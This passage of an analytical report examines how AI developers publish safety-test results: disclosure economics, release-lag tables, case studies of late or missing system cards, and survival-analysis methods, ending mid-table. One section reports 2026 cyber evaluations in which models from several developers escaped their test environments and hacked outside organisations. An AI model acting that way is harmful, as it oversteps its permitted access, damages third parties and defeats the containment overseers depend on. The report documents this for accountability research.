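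This argument supports giving developers a private period for exploratory tests, which they run to look for problems they don't yet understand. It might also support letting a new evaluator start under tighter rules, as SecureBio has. It doesn't support keeping either kind of result secret forever, because publishing a result can't discourage a test the developer has already run.

### What silence shows

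In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that when a company could publish a result and doesn't, people should assume the result is bad. They argued that companies would therefore disclose almost everything without being forced to.

Suppose everyone knows that each developer has run a safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring). Developers can stay silent but can't lie, and publishing has no drawback except revealing the score. If they all stayed silent, the public would assume an average score of 0.5, so every developer with a higher score would publish it. The public would then know that the silent developers had scored below 0.5, and would assume they averaged 0.25. Developers above 0.25 would publish too, lowering the assumed average to 0.125, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain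 from publishing.

AI developers don't behave like this, and an explanation that another economist, Ronald Dye, gave in 1985 fits them well. If outsiders don't know whether a company has the information, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

In Dye's version, imagine 100 models, of which developers have tested 50 at random. Let *t* be the score below which a developer hides its result. The silent group then contains 50 untested models, which would have scored 0.5 on average, and 50*t* tested models with an average of *t*/2. A developer publishes if its score is better than what the public assumes about a silent model, so *t* has to equal the average for the silent group:

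t = (50 × 0.5 + 50t × t/2) / (50 + 50t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so *t* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers hide every result below 0.41 and publish every result above it. If they test a share *p* of their models, the general formula is:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Share of models tested | Developers hide results below | Disclosure rate | Share of silent models with a hidden result |
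|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 51% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 59% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 76% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 91% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, developers withhold fewer of their results, but each missing result becomes more suspicious. If developers test half of their models, a model with no published result has most likely not been tested, but if they test nine in ten, most such models have a withheld result below 0.24. A missing cyber result should therefore worry readers more if the developer is a leading American one that always runs cyber tests than if it is a small company that may not know how to run them.

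The numbers depend on assumptions that are only roughly true. In practice, developers can skip tests they expect to go badly, and publishing has drawbacks. The public also has to notice that results are missing and draw the right conclusion, which most customers won't do. The theory applies even less to GPT-6.1 Astra. It is publicly known that OpenAI tested the model and that some results were disappointing, but OpenAI isn't selling it, so it has no customers to reassure by publishing the scores.

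Still, the theory suggests that telling the public which tests have taken place would be an easy way to get more results published. If a developer announced a biology test and then published nothing, people would assume the worst, so the developer would have a reason to publish even a mediocre score. An announcement also reveals far less than a full report, so few of the arguments for withholding apply to it.

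METR treats information about unreleased models as highly confidential, including which developer it is working with and when. METR (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved can see this information and that they use codenames. The White House doesn't require companies to say whether they took part in its tests.

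## Results published late, and releases with no report

Developers publish some results late, and there are two ways to measure the delay. The completion lag is the time from the end of the evaluation to publication, during which the result stayed private. The release lag is the time from the system's release to publication, during which customers could use the system but not read the result. Outsiders can usually work out only the release lag, because developers announce launches but rarely say when a particular test finished.

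The two lags are related by simple arithmetic:

completion lag = release lag + days from completion to release

Suppose a developer finishes a biology test on 1 March, then releases the model and publishes the result on 10 April. The release lag is zero and the completion lag is 40 days. If the developer postpones both the release and the report to 10 May, the completion lag rises to 70 days but the release lag is still zero. The developer's staff may be using the model throughout the time between the test and the release.

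Testing after the launch makes the release lag longer than the completion lag. If the developer finishes a test 20 days after release and publishes the result the next day, the release lag is 21 days and the completion lag is one day. An outsider who sees only the 21 days can't tell whether the developer was slow to test or slow to publish.

GPT-4o is a rare case in which outsiders can estimate both lags. When OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, it said GPT-4o scored no higher than "Medium" in any of the risk categories the company tracked, but gave no results. In late July OpenAI added a scorecard, dated 8 May, to the model's web page. It gave an overall rating of medium but no ratings for the separate categories. The system card followed on 8 August, so the release lag was 87 days. If OpenAI finished its assessment on 8 May, the completion lag was 92 days.

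### Release dates and report dates

The table covers a few well-known cases from 2024 and 2025 and some of the main releases of 2026. It counts only the developer's own safety results.

| System | Developer | Released | First safety results | Release lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 240 |
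| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 (preview) | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | At most 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
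| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | By 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | No separate card | – |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | Before 9 July 2026 | Below 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 2 September 2026 | By 2 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
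| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September 2026 (restricted) | By 13 October 2026 | At most 13 |

Some of these dates are upper limits. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists only the date Google last updated each card, and the date on xAI's Grok 4 card is also that of its last update. A Google card last updated on release day must have been out by the end of that day, but if the update came later, as with Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier version may have come out in between. DeepSeek took by far the longest, publishing its safety results for R1 in the supplement to a paper in *Nature*.

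The 2026 lags are much shorter than most of the earlier ones, but this is only weak evidence that developers have become faster. The older cases are well known largely because they were late, while o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI documented on release day, attracted less criticism. The table also has no 2026 models from Meta or xAI, and no small models. Among Chinese releases of all sizes, only nine of the 31 with any safety results had them by launch. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro have no lag to average because their waits haven't ended. Leaving them out makes the typical wait look shorter than it was, though there are statistical methods for including unfinished waits.

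GPT-5.6 has a negative lag because OpenAI first released it to a limited group and published a card for that preview, promising an updated version for the general release. *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on the preview card, came out before the general release. The updated card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is dated 9 July. For the preview customers, who got the model earlier, the lag was presumably close to zero.

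The date on a card may also not apply to all of its results. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and, according to its change log, added the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Using the card's original date for those two models would put their results 19 days too early. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another addendum on Luna, dated 29 October. A careful count would date each result rather than each document.

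### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but published no safety report. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release, mentioning development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team run to inform release decisions. The spokesperson also said that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. Google also hadn't answered Nolan and Kahn's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

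Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that, without a model card, outsiders couldn't know whether Google had run any safety evaluations. Google's statement partly answered this, but readers couldn't verify it.

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It lists several kinds of testing before release, including attacks by specialist teams and evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities. It gives no results for either of these. It gives five automated scores, each as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of safety policies fell by 3.6 percentage points for text, 2.1 points across several languages and 4.2 points for prompts with images. Scores for the tone of refusals and for following instructions safely rose by 5.7 and 12.6 points.

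None of these numbers measures how often the model breaks the rules. A fall of 3.6 points could be from 4% to 0.4%, or from 40% to 36.4%. For the assurance evaluations, the card mentions "low violation rates" but gives no figure.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. He suggested two explanations (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Either Google hadn't finished its safety tests when it released the model, and perhaps still hadn't, or it had finished them and had a new policy of holding back the results until the full release. If the first is right, people were using a model that Google hadn't fully tested, but the completion lag may have been short. If the second is right, Google had the results before it released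 the model, so the completion lag was longer than the release lag.

Google said in both the April statement and the card that it did the testing before the release, which fits the second explanation better. But in the statement it named only two kinds of evaluation, and neither was the dangerous-capability testing that Bankston was most concerned about. Google listed that testing in the card but didn't say when any particular test finished.

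Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments. It promised a detailed technical report when the final version became generally available, and said it would publish one per model family. Bankston worried that this would leave out versions Google later adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

Google published the missing results in stages. The first few scores came out 22 days after the model's release. Reed and colleagues included Google's dangerous-capability results in their comparison of reports available that spring. The full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which also covers frontier-capability evaluations, had appeared by July, about three months or more after the release.

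Google's defence depends on not counting the preview as a release. The first card came out 62 days before general availability on 17 June. But members of the public could already use the preview through Google AI Studio, and Google was also offering the model to American college students, so for those users the wait for the card began on 25 March.

### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" argument

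OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and had no plans to write one. AllSides (2025) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

For dangerous capabilities, this is a reasonable argument. If a stronger model stays below a danger threshold, a weaker one probably does too, and repeating every test on it may be wasteful. But outsiders can rely on this only if they can read the stronger model's results, and OpenAI didn't publish those for o3 and o4-mini until two days after it released GPT-4.1. OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the published results for GPT-4o couldn't show that GPT-4.1 was below the threshold. Kahn and Nolan note that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold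 that GPT-4o hadn't.

The argument doesn't work for safeguards, because a less capable model may be worse at refusing dangerous requests. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran its own tests that month. It found that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so an alarming result is good for its business. Still, a system card would normally include such a comparison, and OpenAI could have published its own figures if it disagreed.

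When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal safety results there regularly, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Scores on such pages can count as disclosed results, so anyone looking for late results needs to check them as well as system cards.

### Was GPT-5.4 Pro released without safety tests?

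Parv Mahajan and a co-author made a more serious accusation in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; SOTA means "state of the art"). The model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March together with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The system card covered only Thinking. Mahajan and his co-author thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work, such as biological research. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five benchmarks they compared, though on one of them it was only 0.1 points ahead of Gemini.

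They found the problem by accident. While running a biology benchmark, they used GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. Pro did considerably better, and when they looked for OpenAI's own figures to check this against, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

Commenters corrected the story on two points. Pro versions seem to use the same underlying model as the ordinary ones, with added software that generates several answers and picks the best. People had also complained about missing cards for Pro versions before, starting with o3-pro. Mahajan and his co-author accepted both points in a prominent edit but still recommended that outsiders test such systems.

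OpenAI explained its approach when it released its next model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), updated on 24 April, says the company generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. It tests Pro separately when it judges that the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

The extra computing can make a big difference on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts, and Pro makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer. Pro would then solve the problem about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). Real attempts are less independent and the selection is less reliable, so the true gain would be smaller. OpenAI ran biology tests on GPT-5 Pro because the ordinary version was already close to the "High" danger threshold. It hasn't said publicly whether it ran a similar check on GPT-5.4 Pro.

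The post's title therefore overstates its findings. Mahajan and his co-author acknowledge that OpenAI may have tested Pro internally, although they would bet that it didn't test Pro as thoroughly as Thinking. They did show that Pro had no published safety results of its own. Counting underlying models gives GPT-5.4 a release lag of zero, while counting the products that customers can buy leaves GPT-5.4 Pro with no report. The second count is more useful for judging misuse, since a malicious customer would use the whole product.

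### Results that the tester did not notice

A tester can finish an evaluation without noticing something important that happened in it. In 2026, models from several developers got into outside organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, and two of the developers found out only months later.

| Developer | Date of test | Developer found out | Public disclosure | From test to disclosure | From finding out to disclosure |
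|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic (earliest incident) | April | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days | 6 days |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | 110–140 days | 7–8 weeks |

Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but didn't yet know that its own models were behind the attack. It began investigating suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, and realised on 20 July that the two companies were looking at the same incident. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives these dates. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July, and added in an update on 28 July that its models had also accessed a few outside accounts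 during other evaluations.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two full reports, a 37-page one from OpenAI and a 91-page one from METR and Redwood Research. Both were published on 26 August, 46 days after the attack, though OpenAI had given some of the details in a talk on 5 August.

Anthropic reviewed its old tests because of what OpenAI had disclosed. It started the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm whose test environments it was using, had noticed them, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might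 have taken much longer to find them. It has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Irregular also ran the tests in which Gemini got into three companies' systems, and told Google about them in late July. Google told the companies and federal authorities but not the public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

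The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports Google's explanation that the model did no damage and stopped once it realised its mistake. That might reflect well on the model, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, because the public has an interest in knowing that a test environment failed to contain a model. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model also stopped by itself, and Anthropic published the incident within a week of finding it.

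Google also declined to say which version of Gemini was involved, so its confirmation doesn't count as a disclosed result.

Anthropic and Google took a similar time to publish, counted from the day of the test, but Anthropic published far sooner after noticing its result. Both dates are worth recording. Counting only from when the tester noticed a result would favour testers who rarely check their records, while counting only from the test would make Anthropic's thorough search look like slow publication.

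The release lag can't be measured for some of these results. OpenAI's internal prototype, one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, was never meant for release, so it has no launch date to count from. The same may be true of the internal research model in Anthropic's third incident.

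## How to measure disclosure against the age of a result

GPT-4o's safety results took 87 days to appear and DeepSeek-R1's took 240, but outsiders know these delays only because the results were eventually published. Results that are still private are also delayed, but nobody yet knows by how much. To measure disclosure properly, a researcher has to track every completed evaluation, published or not, and calculate what share is public at each age. Medical statisticians developed most of the methods for this decades ago, because they also study events that haven't happened to everyone yet.

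### The published share at each age

Take all the evaluations that testers completed in one period (a cohort), and let F(a) be the share whose results are public by age *a*, counted from completion. The hazard is the chance that a result still unpublished at the start of an interval comes out during that interval. This table follows an invented cohort of 100 evaluations:

| Month after completion | Unpublished at the start | Came out during the month | Hazard | F(a) at the end |
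|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 21 | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | 49 | 7 | 14% | 58% |
| 4 | 42 | 3 | 7% | 61% |

Fewer results came out in the second month than in the first, but only because fewer were left. The hazard didn't change until the third month, when it halved, and that is when someone waiting for a result should start to worry. The hazards determine F(a):

F(a) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₐ)

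Medical papers usually plot survival, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) defines as the probability of reaching a given time without the event. Here the event is publication, so survival is the probability that a result is still unpublished at age a, and F(a) is one minus that probability.

AI developers publish many of their test results on the day they release a model, and the age of a result on that day varies from test to test. A second curve that plots disclosure against time since the model's release would show the release-day jump more clearly, but it could not include tests of models that are never released.

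A single percentage for all of a developer's tests mixes old results with new ones. Suppose two developers each make 20% of their results public within one month and 70% within two years. The first has 80 tests that are one month old and 20 that are two years old, so 30 of its 100 results are public. The second has 20 new tests and 80 old ones, so 60 are public. The second looks twice as open only because more of its tests are old. For the same reason, a developer that rapidly expands its testing will see its percentage fall even if its disclosure practices don't change. SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure combines releases of very different ages in this way.

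The simplest fix is to compare results at the same age, for example by measuring the share of tests at least six months old that became public within six months. This works, but it excludes all newer tests, which readers usually care about most.

### A Kaplan–Meier estimate on ten evaluations

The Kaplan–Meier method also uses the recent tests. In a hypothetical set of ten evaluations, five became public, at ages of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 months. The other five were still unpublished when a researcher checked, at ages of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 24 months. The simple share is 5/10, or 50%. Using it to estimate the share public by six months treats the tests aged two and four months as failures, even though they are not yet six months old.

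For each age at which a result came out, the researcher counts the results that were unpublished and under observation just before, then calculates the fraction of them that stayed unpublished. A censored result counts only until the age at which the researcher last checked it.

| Age in months | Unpublished and under observation | Came out | Fraction that stayed unpublished | Running product | F(a) |
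|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.800 | 20% |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.700 | 30% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.583 | 42% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.4375 | 56% |

The count falls from eight to six because one result came out at one month and another left at two months, when the researcher last saw it. It falls from six to four for the same two reasons. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* gives this as the general rule: subtract both the events and the censored cases before moving to the next step. The estimated share public by six months is:

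1 − (8/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4) = 1 − 0.4375 ≈ 56%

The extra six points come from the two youngest unpublished results. Judging by the others, the one last seen at two months had a 37.5% chance of coming out by six months (1 − 5/6 × 3/4), and the one last seen at four months had a 25% chance (1 − 3/4). Adding those chances to the five results already public gives 5.625 out of ten, or 56.25%. Dropping the two young results would have given 5/8, or 62.5%, which is too high because it leaves out slower results while still counting the quick ones.

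Ten evaluations are far too few for a real study. The usual 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 27% to 88%.

The method also relies on assumptions that can easily fail in AI testing. One is that each result is published independently of the others. But a single system card can contain 40 results, all published on the same morning. These carry much less information than 40 results from 40 cards, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

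Another assumption is that censored results are as likely to come out later as results still being followed. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because the drug is making them ill. The AI equivalent is a cancelled model. Suppose developers cancelled the models behind the results last seen at 8, 12 and 24 months, and the researcher therefore stopped following those results at five months. Only one result would remain under observation at six months, and it came out, so the estimate would jump from 56% to 100%. The researcher should keep following results on cancelled models, since their developers can still publish them.

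### What published reports alone can't show

Most people who study disclosure don't have a list of completed evaluations, so they measure delays in the reports they can find. Statisticians call such data right-truncated, because a test is missing from it until its result appears. This differs from censoring, where the researcher knows that a test took place and is still waiting for its result.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) use deaths from COVID-19 to explain the problem in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. A researcher wants to know how long the disease takes to kill and has a sample of people who had died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March can be in the sample only if they died within about 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within about five. The sample therefore makes the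 disease seem to kill faster than it does, especially in the most recent cases.

The same thing happens with safety tests. Imagine a developer that completes 12 tests on the last day of every month. It always publishes three of them after one month and three after ten months, and it never publishes the other six. On 31 December, a researcher collects every published report on that year's tests:

| Tests completed in | Reports after one month | Reports after ten months | Average delay |
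|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 6 | 6 | 5.5 months |
| March to November | 27 | 0 | 1 month |
| December | 0 | 0 | – |

The researcher would conclude that the developer had become more than five times faster in March, when its behaviour hadn't changed at all.

Epidemiologists can correct this with a method that Seaman and colleagues describe. It runs Kaplan–Meier backwards, from the longest delay to the shortest, and at each delay uses only tests old enough for a delay that long to have been observed. By 31 December, only the January and February tests were old enough for a ten-month delay. Six of their 12 reports took ten months, so the method correctly estimates that half of the delays are ten months and half are one month.

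A related technique, nowcasting, predicts how many reports are still to come. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) uses it to estimate how many people have fallen ill but do not yet appear in the official count. Insurers use a similar technique, called the chain ladder, for accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet. In the example, the number of reports from the January and February tests doubled from six at one month to 12 at ten months. The March to November tests have 27 reports so far, and doubling that gives 54, which is exactly the number that will eventually appear. The forecast would be wrong if the developer had changed its disclosure habits in the meantime.

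But neither method can detect the six tests a month that the developer never publishes. If the developer kept 600 results a month secret instead of six, the researcher would have the same 39 reports and get the same answers. Seaman and colleagues show that the data impose this limit on any method. When some delays are longer than the period of observation, the researcher can learn how the shorter delays are distributed, but not what share of all cases have longer ones. Fitting a smooth curve to the observed delays produces a figure for that share, but the figure comes from the curve's assumed shape, and a good fit doesn't make it reliable.

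An insurer can accept this, because an accident that never leads to a claim costs it nothing. But with disclosure, people most want to know about the results that never become public. With a full list of the 144 tests, an ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate on 31 December would show 25% of results public at one month and 50% at ten months.

Researchers can also introduce truncation by accident. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that deleting censored cases from a data set has the same effect as never having had them. A researcher who has a full list of tests but removes the unpublished ones, because they have no delay to average, loses the most useful part of the list.

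They also recommend grouping cases by when the delay started instead of when it ended. For safety tests, that means following the evaluations completed in 2026 rather than measuring the age of the tests in reports published in 2026. The second approach misstates the average delay when the amount of testing changes. If a developer doubles its testing every year and publishes half of its results immediately and the rest a year later, the true average delay is six months. But two-thirds of the reports it publishes in any one year will be immediate, because that year's batch of tests is twice as large as the previous one, and the average delay will appear to be four months.

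### Curves that level off below 100%

In many diseases some patients never relapse, so the curve of relapses rises and then goes flat. The mixture cure model describes this pattern. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits it to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. It treats the population as two groups, one that will have the event eventually and one that never will. Let *q* be the share of results that never come out, and let G(a) be the share of the other results that are public by age *a*. Then:

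F(a) = (1 − q) × G(a)

Published reports alone can show, at best, G(a), the share of eventually published results that are public by age a. A full list of tests also shows F(a), the share of all results that are public by that age. Once G(a) reaches 100%, F(a) stays at 1 − q, where q is the share of results that are never published. In the ten-evaluation example, F(a) reaches 56% at six months and is still 56% at 24 months, which suggests that about 44% of the results will never be published.

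That conclusion needs long follow-up. If half of all results are public after a year, the other half may never appear (q = 50%, G = 100%), or every result may appear eventually (q = 0%, G = 50%). A mixture is also possible, such as q = 20% and G = 62.5%. All three give F = 50%. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that telling such cases apart requires observation to continue past the latest age at which an event can still happen. They illustrate this with one arm of a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years. The full curve ends in a long flat stretch, with no events for more than a year. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve is still falling and has no flat part to interpret.

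Judging by eye whether a curve has levelled off can lead researchers to overestimate the share of cases in which the event never happens, according to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024). Here, that would mean accusing developers of withholding results that were only late. Researchers who stopped tracking DeepSeek-R1 six months after its release would have counted its safety results as never published, but they appeared in *Nature* two months later.

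Formal tests exist, but they can be overconfident. One from the statisticians Maller and Zhou starts with the gap between the longest observation (24 months in the example) and the last event (6 months). It then counts how many events fall within a window of that width, ending at the last event. The gap here is 18 months, so the window covers all five publications, and the test statistic is:

(1 − 5/10)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

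A statistic below 0.05 counts as sufficient follow-up, so the example passes easily. But it would fail without the two unpublished results last seen at 12 and 24 months, because the gap would shrink to two months, only one publication would fall in the window, and the statistic would be (1 − 1/8)⁸, or about 0.34. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that this test is prone to passing data with insufficient follow-up, and they describe several newer tests.

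They also describe a more practical check, in which another team fitted cure models to data from an earlier and a later date in each of six cancer trials. The early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, and nobody could have predicted whether they would be higher or lower.

"Never" is also too strong for most unpublished results. A result that has stayed private for three years may have a hazard close to zero, but a leak, a lawsuit or a new law could still bring it out. Cure models of deaths have the same problem, since every patient eventually dies, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues interpret the flat part of the survival curve as a group whose risk has become negligible.

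### Ageing and changes in practice

Older results may be more public because they have had more time to come out, or because developers used to be more open. A single count can't distinguish these explanations. The table gives two invented histories, in which testers complete each cohort at the end of the year:

| History | Tests completed in | Public at end of 2024 | Public at end of 2025 | Public at end of 2026 |
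|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow publication | 2024 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Slow publication | 2025 | – | 20% | 40% |
| Slow publication | 2026 | – | – | 20% |
| Growing secrecy | 2024 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Growing secrecy | 2025 | – | 40% | 40% |
| Growing secrecy | 2026 | – | – | 20% |

In the first history, developers publish 20% of each year's results at once and another 20% in each later year, and this pattern never changes. In the second, they publish results at once or not at all, and the share they publish falls every year. In both cases, a researcher who first counts at the end of 2026 finds that 60% of the results from 2024, 40% from 2025 and 20% from 2026 are public. A count at the end of 2025 would have given different figures for the two histories, which is a good reason to count more than once.

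Repeated counts may still leave the cause of a change in disclosure unclear, because time can affect disclosure in three ways. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* defines them for health research. An age effect comes from a case growing older. A period effect comes from events at a particular time and can reach every age group at once, as a war or famine does. A cohort effect is shared by all cases that started at the same time. For safety tests, a period effect might come from a scandal that makes developers publish both old and new results, and a cohort effect might come from a stricter contract that covers every test completed from 2026 onwards.

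A result's age equals the date of observation minus the date of completion, so the whole slow-publication history could also be explained without any ageing. Public pressure could make all results 20 percentage points more likely to be public with each calendar year, while each new cohort starts 20 points lower because developers are becoming more secretive. Together, these two trends would produce exactly the same number in every cell as slow publication. The two explanations would also lead to the same forecasts for as long as the trends continued, but to different predictions about what would happen if the pressure stopped.

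The problem is general. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows that one can add any amount to the slopes of the age and cohort effects, subtract the same amount from the slope of the period effect, and get an equally good fit. Researchers can force a single answer by adding an assumption, such as no period effect. But according to *Age-period-cohort analysis with a constant-relative-variation constraint*, different assumptions often lead to contradictory results, and researchers don't agree on which is best. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a team that used an added assumption to decide whether autism had become more common or doctors had become more likely to diagnose it. A critic pointed out that the method could as easily have produced the opposite answer.

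Only straight-line trends cause this problem, since sudden changes and bends remain visible. If the hazard tripled in the same month for results of every age, the cause would almost certainly be something that happened that month. If it changed only for tests completed after a particular date, a policy covering new tests would be more likely. A researcher can look for jumps around known events, such as a new law or a change in a company's contracts. For a straight-line trend, the honest course is to publish the curve for each cohort and say that more than one explanation fits.

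### Missing dates in academic papers

All of this requires a completion date for every test, and even academic papers on AI usually don't give one. The best evidence comes from *Frontier Lag*, for which Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a research catalogue, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and 1 April 2026. From 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that reported a numerical result from testing at least one named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Their main question was how far the tested models lagged behind the best available.

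A DeepSeek model did most of the coding from titles and abstracts. Gringras and Salahshoor separately coded a sample by hand to check its more subjective judgements. They could get machine-readable full text for 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total, and had the DeepSeek model search it for the date of the tests. They instructed it not to substitute another date, such as that of submission, publication or the tested model's release.

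Of the 4,757 papers that gave usable output, 877 (18.4%) stated when the tests took place. The estimated odds of stating a date fell by 5% a year, but chance could easily explain a change of that size (p = 0.34).

Reporting of test settings seems to have improved a little from a very low level. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether each paper disclosed every setting that applied to its model, such as how researchers prompted it, whether it could use tools and whether reasoning mode was on.

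| Year of paper | Papers that disclosed every applicable setting |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.60% |
| 2024 | 0.95% |
| 2025 | 1.20% |
| 2026 (to April) | 3.00% |

Only 36 of 3,052 papers did so across the whole period, so a few more or fewer in 2026 would noticeably change the last figure.

These are academic papers, and developers' safety tests may be better or worse documented. The papers with full text are also not typical of the rest. About half are medical, and medical papers gave a date more often than coding papers did (28% against 5%), so the share for all 18,574 papers could well be below 18.4%. An earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that 50.9% gave the date on which the researchers queried the model, which suggests that reporting the date isn't hard when a journal or field expects it.

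Nobody can calculate the age of a result without the date of the test. The publication date marks only the end of the delay. The model's release date sets a maximum age for outside researchers' results, since they can't normally test a model before its release, but the remaining range can be wide. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was still the model that papers from early 2026 most often tested, so GPT-4o results in a March 2026 paper could be anywhere from a few weeks to 22 months old. The release date sets no such limit for developers' own results, because developers test models before release.

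Where no test date was available, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They then varied this assumption. If the tests took place on the day of publication, the typical paper's model was 14.84 points behind the best one on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI ability. If they took place a year earlier, when fewer better models existed, it was only 3.83 points behind. Among the papers that gave a date, the gap was 3.52 points. There was a gap under every assumption, but its size depends heavily on the test date, which most papers did not give.

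An assumed date is useless for measuring publication delay, because a study that assigned each undated paper a delay of 180 days would then find a typical delay of 180 days.

The audit also contains only published papers, so it has the truncation problem described above and can't show how many AI tests academics leave unpublished. Developers may be no better at recording details. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the entries in their database of public results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and that the problem was worst where developers reported on their own models.

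### A protocol for measuring disclosure

A sound study would start with a list of evaluations drawn from the testers' own logs and would record the same fields for each one:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
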